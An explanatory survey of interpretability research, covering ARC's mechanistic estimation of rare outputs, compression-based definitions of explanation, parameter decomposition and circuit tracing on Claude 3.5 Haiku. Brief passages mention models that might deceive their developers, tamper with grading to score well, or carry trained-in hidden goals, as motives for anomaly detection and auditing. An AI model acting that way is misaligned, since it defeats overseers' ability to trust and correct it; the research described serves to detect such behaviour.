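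The results on rare events matter most for ARC's purposes, because it wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is nearly useless for an event with a probability of one in a million. It usually finds no cases and returns 0, and if it finds one, it returns 1/5,695, which is far too high. The algorithm's relative error was under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, and it outperformed the other methods until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller.

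Their comparison with simpler methods suggests why. One method used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the value before the threshold, then assumed the value was normally distributed. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, which affect the tails of a distribution much more than its centre.

The matching sampling principle is also weak for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a post on LessWrong, points out that guessing zero has a very small absolute error when an event is rare. For a probability of one in a million, this guess has a squared error of 10⁻¹². Sampling with 5,695 runs has an average squared error of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so guessing zero satisfies the principle's error bound without providing any information. An estimator for catastrophes therefore has to be much more accurate than sampling.

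ARC had previously studied rare outputs in small language models. Jacob Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* describes tests on transformers with one to four layers, in which methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output likely and then corrects for having favoured them, did better still. ARC's researchers have since turned to simpler networks with random weights.

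### Depth, running time and a public contest

The advantage over sampling disappears as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, so doubling the depth can multiply the error by eight when K is 3. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth in this way, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers, sampling was already better than the fourth-order version of the algorithm. Narrow networks are also difficult, and in some of them tracking more cumulants made the estimates worse, as it did for exclusive-or.

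The method's results were also generally less favourable when measured by running time instead of operation count, though it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. The researchers attribute this mainly to a small share of the operations that they implemented inefficiently, and they expect better code to remove most of the difference.

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The first scored phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep so that cumulant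 propagation would be more competitive.

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) describes a mechanistic entry that kept a compressed summary of the fourth cumulants. Its error at layer 32 was 77 per cent lower than the third-order algorithm's and 48 per cent lower than the fourth-order algorithm's, and it used roughly 1/200 of the latter's compute. However, its error was still 7.94 times that of a good quasi-Monte Carlo rule. Another contestant tested an estimator with the exact means and covariances at every layer and found that it would have placed only about fifth. Better estimates of these statistics would therefore not have been enough to win, and a mechanistic method for deep networks probably needs a richer description of the activations.

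### From random weights to trained ones

Explaining random networks is useful mainly as a step toward explaining trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step would be a method for updating the advice after each training step.

The current algorithm relies on high-order cumulants being small, but training can make some of them large. ARC suggests that the advice could identify which cumulants to track. ARC also suggests that it could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, which would be a compressed description of the network. ARC doubts that this second idea works exactly as stated. For example, if a network began by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, a compressed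 description of the scrambled result might be more useful than one of the weights.

Progress on trained weights has been limited to small cases. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. Cumulant propagation is unsuitable for these networks because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC instead uses the advice to supply the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, but it must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients, which is difficult. When it announced the contest, ARC still described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that, on the general problem of turning structure into advice, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

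Wu and colleagues showed that mechanistic estimates can be used to train a network. They trained a student network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random teacher with 16, by reducing an estimate of the student's error that used no samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time.

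### Finding the advice

Under the matching sampling principle, good advice only has to exist. David Matolcsi's 2025 series on obstacles in ARC's research agenda discusses the harder problem of finding it. ARC addresses this problem in a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s), with a running time at most proportional to T's. The error bound is the same, except that it also averages over seeds. If explaining a network took as much compute as training it, the total compute would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

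In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who is returning as ARC's executive director, says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His argument for optimism is that mathematicians have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and have also explained them by hand. But people chose those phenomena partly because they could make sense of them, whereas training selects only for performance.

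A network's weights alone may not be enough to explain it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Analysing weights obfuscated in this way would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. An explanation would then depend on the network's history, as in CarolusRenniusVitellius's proposal for defining circuits. The plan would not help a researcher who has only the finished weights.

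A record of training is not necessarily useful advice either. The same account considers AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed together describe the trained network briefly and completely, but using this description means repeating the training. The account suggests supplementing it with a series of longer programs, each faster than the last.

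### Real inputs and unusual reasons

Cumulant propagation starts from a known distribution of inputs, but the distribution of real inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot, is unknown and can't be found by deduction alone. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The justification is that training may have optimised the model to look good, and perhaps to deceive its developers, but nothing has optimised the world's data for that purpose. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and the researcher estimates the mean from samples and then deduces the model's average output. ARC has spent very little time on more realistic cases.

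An accurate average also doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. A model might usually get a good score by solving the problem, but on one input get it by tampering with the grading. ARC calls the task of flagging such an input mechanistic anomaly detection. It would require a definition of when two good results have different causes, much as explanatory faithfulness requires a way to distinguish the transformers that sort from those that count. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned this goal into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models perform well at all.

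## Explanation as compression and composition

ARC's explanations need not make sense to people. Other researchers keep a human reader in view and limit an explanation by its description length, the number of bits it takes to state under a fixed code. Statisticians call the underlying rule the minimum description length principle. It prefers whatever makes the whole message shortest:

total length = bits for the explanation + bits for what it leaves out

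Suppose a network has ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Listing its answer to every input takes 1,024 bits. If the rule "answer yes when most inputs are yes" takes 50 bits to write and fails on three inputs, the rule and its exceptions, at 10 bits each, take about 80 bits in total. By this standard, a 200-bit rule with no exceptions is worse, and so is a 5-bit rule with 20 exceptions, which takes about 205 bits. Counting the bits for exceptions penalizes unfaithfulness, while counting the bits for the rule keeps the explanation from growing into a copy of the network.

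### Choosing a dictionary size

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then sends the active latents and their strengths for each activation. Over a large dataset, the cost of the decoder becomes negligible. If k of the D latents are active and each strength takes B bits, an activation costs at most about

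k(B + log₂ D)

because log₂ D bits are enough to name one latent. Enlarging the dictionary usually lowers k but raises log₂ D, so the best size lies somewhere between the extremes.

For one layer of GPT-2, an existing autoencoder has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active at a time. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 coordinates directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair. The autoencoder captures only 93 per cent of the variance, and the 1,405 bits do not cover the rest. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text needs only one active latent, but identifying it takes about 2,000 bits. Their paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, which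 doesn't follow from its formula.

For a fairer comparison, the same researchers trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. They rounded the latents' activation strengths as coarsely as that error allowed and calculated the length of each code. Small dictionaries needed many active latents, which looked like fragments of digits. Very large ones had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The shortest code came from a medium-sized dictionary, whose latents looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. Sparsity alone would have favoured the latents that nearly copied whole digits. However, the evidence comes from one small dataset, and the method requires training many autoencoders to select one.

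Description length can also discourage feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both".

| Inputs with both features | Dictionary | Average active latents | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
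| 8% (correlated) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% (correlated) | A only, B only, both | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The split dictionary is always sparser, but it gives a shorter description only when the features often occur together. By this criterion, an autoencoder should keep "blue" and "square" separate if colour and shape vary independently.

This result depends on using a code that counts the bits for each latent separately and then adds them. Ayonrinde and colleagues chose this code because they want readers to be able to understand each latent without knowing the others, a property they call independent additivity. A code based on the joint probabilities of the latents would give both dictionaries the same description length, 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second, because each set of latents determines the other. The preference for unsplit features therefore comes from an assumption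 about readers that the researchers built into the code.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights that compute a network's activations, whereas autoencoders describe the activations themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in early 2025. They look for simple components that add up to the network's original weights, with only a few components needed for each input.

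The toy model that stores two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1), has a good decomposition, W = (1, 0) + (0, −1). If only the first feature is active, at strength x > 0, the model computes ReLU(x, −x) = (x, 0). Deleting the second component changes −x to 0, but ReLU maps both to 0. The output stays the same, so this input needs only the first component.

The original method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, and it recovered components of this kind in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, report that it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. Their replacement, which ablates components at random, recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately and avoided shrinking the weights.

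Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then extended the approach to a complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent c reads one direction of the incoming activation, V_c, and writes to one direction of the output, U_c. The matrix Δ is the part of the original weight matrix that the sum of subcomponents leaves out. A second network predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. The researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask value anywhere from g_c to 1, so one with importance 0 can be weakened by any amount and one with importance 1 stays unchanged.

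Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | Change in the output under random masks | Faithfulness |
| Adversarial ablation | Change in the output under the most damaging masks found | Faithfulness |
| Importance | Σ g_cᵖ | Few subcomponents per input |
| Frequency | Σ g_cᵖ · log₂(1 + total of g_cᵖ over the batch) | Simple subcomponents |
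| Remainder | Squared size of Δ | Subcomponents add up to the weights |

The frequency loss encourages splitting a subcomponent that does two jobs. If one subcomponent is fully important at 100 positions, it adds 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666, to the loss. Two subcomponents that are each fully important at 50 of those positions add only about 567 in total. The importance loss is 100 in both cases.

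The masks cover many combinations because ablating all the unimportant parts together is too weak a test. In the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), setting both hidden neurons to zero leaves the output at 0, but setting only h2 to zero raises it to 2. Both neurons matter, but their effects cancel. A lookup table would also pass the weak test if it had a separate component for each training input that reproduced the network's output for that input alone. Each input would then need only one component, although the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. The stricter test rules this out, because components made for other inputs interfere when they are left partly on.

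The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the decomposition covered the roughly 28 million outside the embeddings. It was the largest network anyone had fully decomposed in this way when the paper appeared. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Running the model with only the important ones raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition offered a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained with the same objectives.

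The adversarial results are worse. The divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after a 20-step search for damaging masks and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can severely degrade the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can combine small amounts of noise from many parts that hardly matter, but they can't say how much robustness is enough. They also say they lack a principled measure of a subcomponent's simplicity. Their losses shorten the description of the weights used on each input, but weights with a short description may still carry out a complicated computation.

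### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a measure of complexity that doesn't require dividing a network into parts. It considers all the weights near a trained solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², the region is the interval from −√ε to √ε, so its length is 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the two intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2. The flatter minimum has the lower coefficient because the weight can move further from it before the loss exceeds ε.

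The coefficient λ is closely related to description length. Stating the weights precisely enough to keep the loss within ε takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits, so each halving of ε adds λ bits. If d weights all matter separately, λ is d/2, but redundancy lowers it. Two weights that affect the loss only through their product, as in (w₁w₂)², have λ = 1/2 instead of 1.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues (2023) instead sample weights near the trained solution w*, with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), and estimate

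λ ≈ nβ( average L(w) − L(w*) )

Here L is the loss, n is the number of training examples, and β controls how far the samples spread. The average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives 1/2 and 1/4.

Researchers have used the coefficient to detect stages of training. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked it in a small two-layer language model. Changes in the coefficient coincided with the model learning common pairs of tokens, then learning longer sequences, and then forming the induction heads that continue repeated text. In the toy model of superposition, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that sudden drops in loss came with increases in the coefficient, as the model moved from one arrangement of feature directions to another.

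Hoogland's team had to find the induction heads by examining attention patterns and behaviour, because the coefficient did not identify them. The coefficient can show that a solution has become more complex, but not what the solution computes. It also can't help choose between explanations of the same weights. For a given loss, the exclusive-or network has the same λ whether one explains it by counting or by OR and AND. Later researchers calculated the coefficient for one attention head at a time, or for one kind of text. This narrows down where a change happened, but someone still has to work out what the head does.

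### Parts and their connections

Compositional definitions start from the parts. Gauderis and colleagues build on a 2024 proposal by Tull and colleagues that uses category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. A compositional model consists of a diagram of boxes joined by wires (its syntax) and a function ⟦f⟧ computed by each box f (its semantics). Connecting these functions in the same way as the boxes must give the function of the whole diagram.

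An interpretation consists of two maps. I_S assigns explanations to boxes, and I_C assigns explanations to functions. They must agree:

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Two boxes that compute the same function must therefore get the same explanation. Tull and colleagues show that decision trees and linear models fit this definition, since every part of them can have an explanation. A compositionally faithful interpretation must also let a reader reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, with error at most ε.

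The two hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network can serve as boxes. A reader who sees the label "a and b" on h2 can reconstruct its value exactly. From the label "a or b" on h1, the reader would reconstruct 1 at (1, 1), where h1 is 2. If ε is below 1, h1 needs a label such as "the number of ones". The label "a or b" was valid under causal abstraction because the translation treated 1 and 2 as the same value.

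Gauderis and colleagues measure the length of an explanation as the sum of the bits needed to describe the wiring, specify the functions in the boxes, and explain those functions to a person. They calculate the first two terms for a linear classifier that scores two animals and two colours from 64 inputs. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
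|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour boxes that both read a shared box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour box reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last diagram is the shortest and also shows that the network classifies colour and animal separately. The diagram is faithful only if the eight deleted weights had almost no effect.

The table leaves out the difficulty of explaining the boxes to a person, which is the hard part. Compression can replace familiar parts with fewer but stranger ones. Gauderis and colleagues say that a shorter diagram improves an explanation only if the reduction in length is at least as large as any increase in the difficulty of explaining its boxes. They prove that this condition always holds when the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. But finding such a code requires knowing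 which models are easier to interpret, so most of the problem remains in choosing the code.

### Four symmetries

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a particular user. It proposes four conditions and calls them symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

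| Symmetry | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user's prediction from a translated input matches the model's translated output | Told that two bits differ, a user predicts that the exclusive-or network will output 1 |
| Information invariance | A much smaller summary keeps everything about the input that is relevant to the output | The sum of twenty bits, for a network that depends only on their sum |
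| Concept-closure invariance | A translated term applies to the same objects | Translating "black" as "noir" passes, but translating it as "un" fails |
| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about | Exclusive-or passes for some users and fails for others |

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a student who thinks only in weighted sums and a researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). A version of exclusive-or with random outputs is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. The extra term is the same function as h2 in the running example.

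The definition is precise about users in principle, but it takes as given the set of models a user can reason about. Measuring that set for a real person would require its own research project. Barbiero and colleagues also only hypothesise that four symmetries are enough. Ordinary deep networks and sparse autoencoders fail the structural condition because their form is too unrestricted. Gauderis and colleagues point out that such strict conditions are more useful for designing interpretable models than for explaining existing networks.

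### Is explanatory faithfulness well defined?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanatory faithfulness is well defined because every trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one. They also set four criteria for a valid mechanistic explanation:

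- Model-level: it explains the network itself, and not the software around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Their case for a unique ur-explanation adapts the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be miraculous if they were far from the truth. Similarly, it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation that accurately predicts the activations at every layer, including after interventions, were badly wrong.

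That is a reasonable argument that a successful explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't establish that only one explanation can succeed. The count explanation and the OR-and-AND explanation both succeed for the exclusive-or network. How closely an explanation matches a network is well defined once someone fixes the inputs, the translation and the error measure. The existence of a single correct explanation is still a conjecture.

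The four criteria don't select a good explanation either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a complete record of the network's calculations on an input meets all of them. They therefore add a list of explanatory virtues, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. With E for the explanation and x for the data, the main ones are:

| Virtue | Measure |
|---|---|
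| Accuracy | P(x given E) |
| Precision | Average log P(x given E), if E is true |
| Co-explanation | log of P(x given E), minus the same for each observation separately |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) |
| Simplicity | Number of entities, number of bits, or length of the shortest program |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit raises log P(x given E) − k(E), where k is complexity |
| Lawfulness | Appeal to general principles |

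For example, an explanation might imply that two fair coin tosses always match. It would then give "heads, heads" a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent tosses, so its co-explanation score would be one bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that published circuits are weak on this virtue because researchers usually study each circuit alone.

Being hard to vary is another form of the description-length principle. Sending the data x to someone who already has the explanation E takes −log₂ P(x given E) bits. If k is also measured in bits, an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the total message.

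The list can show what a method neglects, but it doesn't rank explanations by itself. The virtues can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weigh them according to their own goals. Even the three measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, as the number of active latents and the number of bits did for independent features.

### Whose code, and whose concepts

Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program removes some of this freedom. A classical theorem shows that the shortest programs for the same object in two programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can determine which explanation counts as simplest when the explanations are short enough to read. For example, a reader who thinks in logic gates will find "OR but not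 AND" a short description of exclusive-or, while one who thinks in numbers may prefer "exactly one".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. Choosing a method already involves assumptions. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are sparse and linear. Someone who wants to steer a model may be satisfied with a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

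A more serious possibility is that a network relies on concepts that people could not understand even with good teaching and unlimited time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak principle is that humans can understand most of what is important. They offer no argument that either is true, and leave the definition of the complexity class to future work. But they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak principle is true. ARC's estimators could still work if the weak principle were false.

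Gauderis and colleagues suggest a way to test this optimism on a particular network. A researcher would choose a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of parts people tend to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones, and then try to compress the network with it. If no compression is possible, they say, the network has no simpler interpretation of that kind. In practice, a failed search would be hard to interpret, because the network might have no such interpretation or the search might not have been good enough to find it.

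## How far the theories are used on large models

Researchers who study large language models rarely apply any of these definitions in full. They usually combine parts of several into a working method and then run whatever checks are practical. A well-documented example is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

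### A graph for one prompt

Circuit tracing begins by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the perceptron outputs at that layer and all later ones:

aₖ = σ(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁,ₖa₁ + D₂,ₖa₂ + … + Dₖ,ₖaₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ contains the activations of that layer's latents, and ŷₖ is the estimated perceptron output. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

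Substituting the transcoder for the perceptron layers gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the test included only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

A local replacement model, built for a single prompt, exactly reproduces the original model's activations and outputs on that prompt. It adds a constant error term to each layer's reconstruction to make up the difference from the true output, and it keeps the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original run.

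The exclusive-or network shows that this match can fail when the input changes but the error term stays fixed. Suppose a replacement includes h1 but has nothing corresponding to h2. At (1, 1) it outputs 2 instead of 0, so an error term of −2 corrects the output. If b then changes to 0 and the error term stays at −2, the replacement outputs −1, while the network outputs 1.

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are input tokens, active latents, error terms and possible output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the value

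A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths between them. The edges into a latent add up to its value before σ is applied. A full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The researchers then group related latents by hand.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Some latents respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Others indicate that the sum is around 92, and the two groups together favour 95.

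The model needs an intermediate step like "6 plus 9" because a latent that receives separate contributions p(a) and q(b) from the two numbers cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Such a latent is active when g(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) exceeds a threshold. Since g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4), a latent that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same identity prevents a linear function from computing exclusive-or.

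### What the checks measure

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens and not from error terms. To calculate it, the researchers take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these values in a matrix A, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

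For example, suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one latent and the rest from an error term, and the latent gets 75 per cent of its input from a token and the rest from another error term. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A second score, completeness, gives partial credit for the share of each important node's input that does not come from error terms.

In one example graph, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. Neither score measures whether the original model uses the paths in the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues tested that by intervening on the model.

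| Check | Result | Property measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement without error terms | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts | Average behavioural faithfulness | Whether the steps match |
| Local replacement on its own prompt | Exact match | None, because the error terms guarantee it | Behaviour after any change |
| Replacement score | 0.61 in one graph | How much of the output the graph traces to the input | Whether the model uses those paths |
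| Ablate one latent, measure another | Rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores | Causal links between pairs of latents | Exact sizes of effects, and changes in attention |
| Make the same change in both models | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later | Approximate causal abstraction | Effects many layers later, where the match is much worse |

The last check is the closest to the definition of causal abstraction because it compares the effects of matching interventions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4 even one layer after the intervention. This check gives an average over sampled interventions, whereas the verified bounds on replacement models described earlier cover every activation in a stated set.

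Interventions on individual graphs were coarser still. The researchers usually changed a whole group of latents, at whichever layers gave the largest effect, and checked whether the effects went in the predicted direction. In the addition example, reversing the activity of the latents for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Reversing those for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiment is therefore better evidence for separate paths for digits and size than for an exact account of the calculation.

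The graphs can also omit the most important step. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the answer. It does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", since the method takes attention patterns as given. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal to its origin.

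Combining layers makes graphs easier to read but can misrepresent the computation. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph reduced the repeated Copenhagen latents to a single early step. If the original model uses the longer chain, the simpler graph is less faithful.

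Researchers outside Anthropic can also run the method, using a library for models with public weights that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

### Benchmarks with known answers

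Nobody knows the true algorithm behind Haiku's answers, so nobody can check an attribution graph against it. Compiled transformers avoid this problem, but they may not resemble networks that learned from data. As a compromise, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a network trained to perform indirect-object identification through a known circuit. They score a discovery method by the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

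The benchmark also covers four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Here the true circuit is unknown, so the circuit track uses a faithfulness score:

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

The measure m is a logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits that contain between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the model. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve, and the circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1.

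These summaries can favour different methods. If one method's circuits scored 1.2 at every size and another's scored 0.9, the first would have the better performance ratio (1.2 against 0.9) but the worse distance (0.2 against 0.1). The first method's circuits would do the task better than the full model, perhaps because they leave out components that lower the right answer's score. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps performance, but a faithful account of the model should include the omitted components.

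The causal-variable track uses interchange interventions to test submissions, each consisting of an alignment map and a location in the model. Distributed alignment search did best in the original comparison, while sparse-autoencoder latents did no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search had the advantage of training on the algorithm's answers, which autoencoders do not use. On the circuit track, the best methods either estimated each component's effect or trained a mask over components.

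*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on the causal-variable track from methods that use non-linear functions in training. These gains are harder to interpret than gains on an ordinary benchmark because of the triviality theorem for unrestricted alignment maps. The benchmark's hidden test set provides some protection because its indirect objects are names that do not appear in the public training data, but it might not expose a parasite feature.

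### Training for small circuits

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to describe. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares their circuits with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the sparse models' circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day.

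The ablation test was also stricter. OpenAI's researchers replaced ablated activations with their means over the entire pretraining data, so the circuit itself had to supply the signal that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues used means over similar sentences, which keep that signal. Gao acknowledges that the stricter test is still weaker than causal scrubbing, and that neurons picked at random from the model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

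Weight-sparse models are trained as new models, so their circuits do not explain existing ones. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models, for example by tying a sparse model's activations to those of an ordinary model on a narrow set of inputs. He does not expect weight-sparse training itself to scale to the most capable models, but he hopes that a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1 would reveal patterns that make larger models easier to study.

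### What the laboratories now prioritise

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that the field's progress disappointed them and that most existing techniques struggle with long chains of reasoning and with models that act as agents. The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate for ablated components, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.

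Their experience with autoencoders shaped the new approach. For much of 2024 they had tried to reduce error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how small the error had to be for any purpose. They learned more from practical tests, including those described earlier that gave negative results on harmful intent. They now choose a "proxy task", such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and try the simplest methods first. They still consider ambitious reverse-engineering one reasonable approach among several, but want to judge it by practical results too.

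Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

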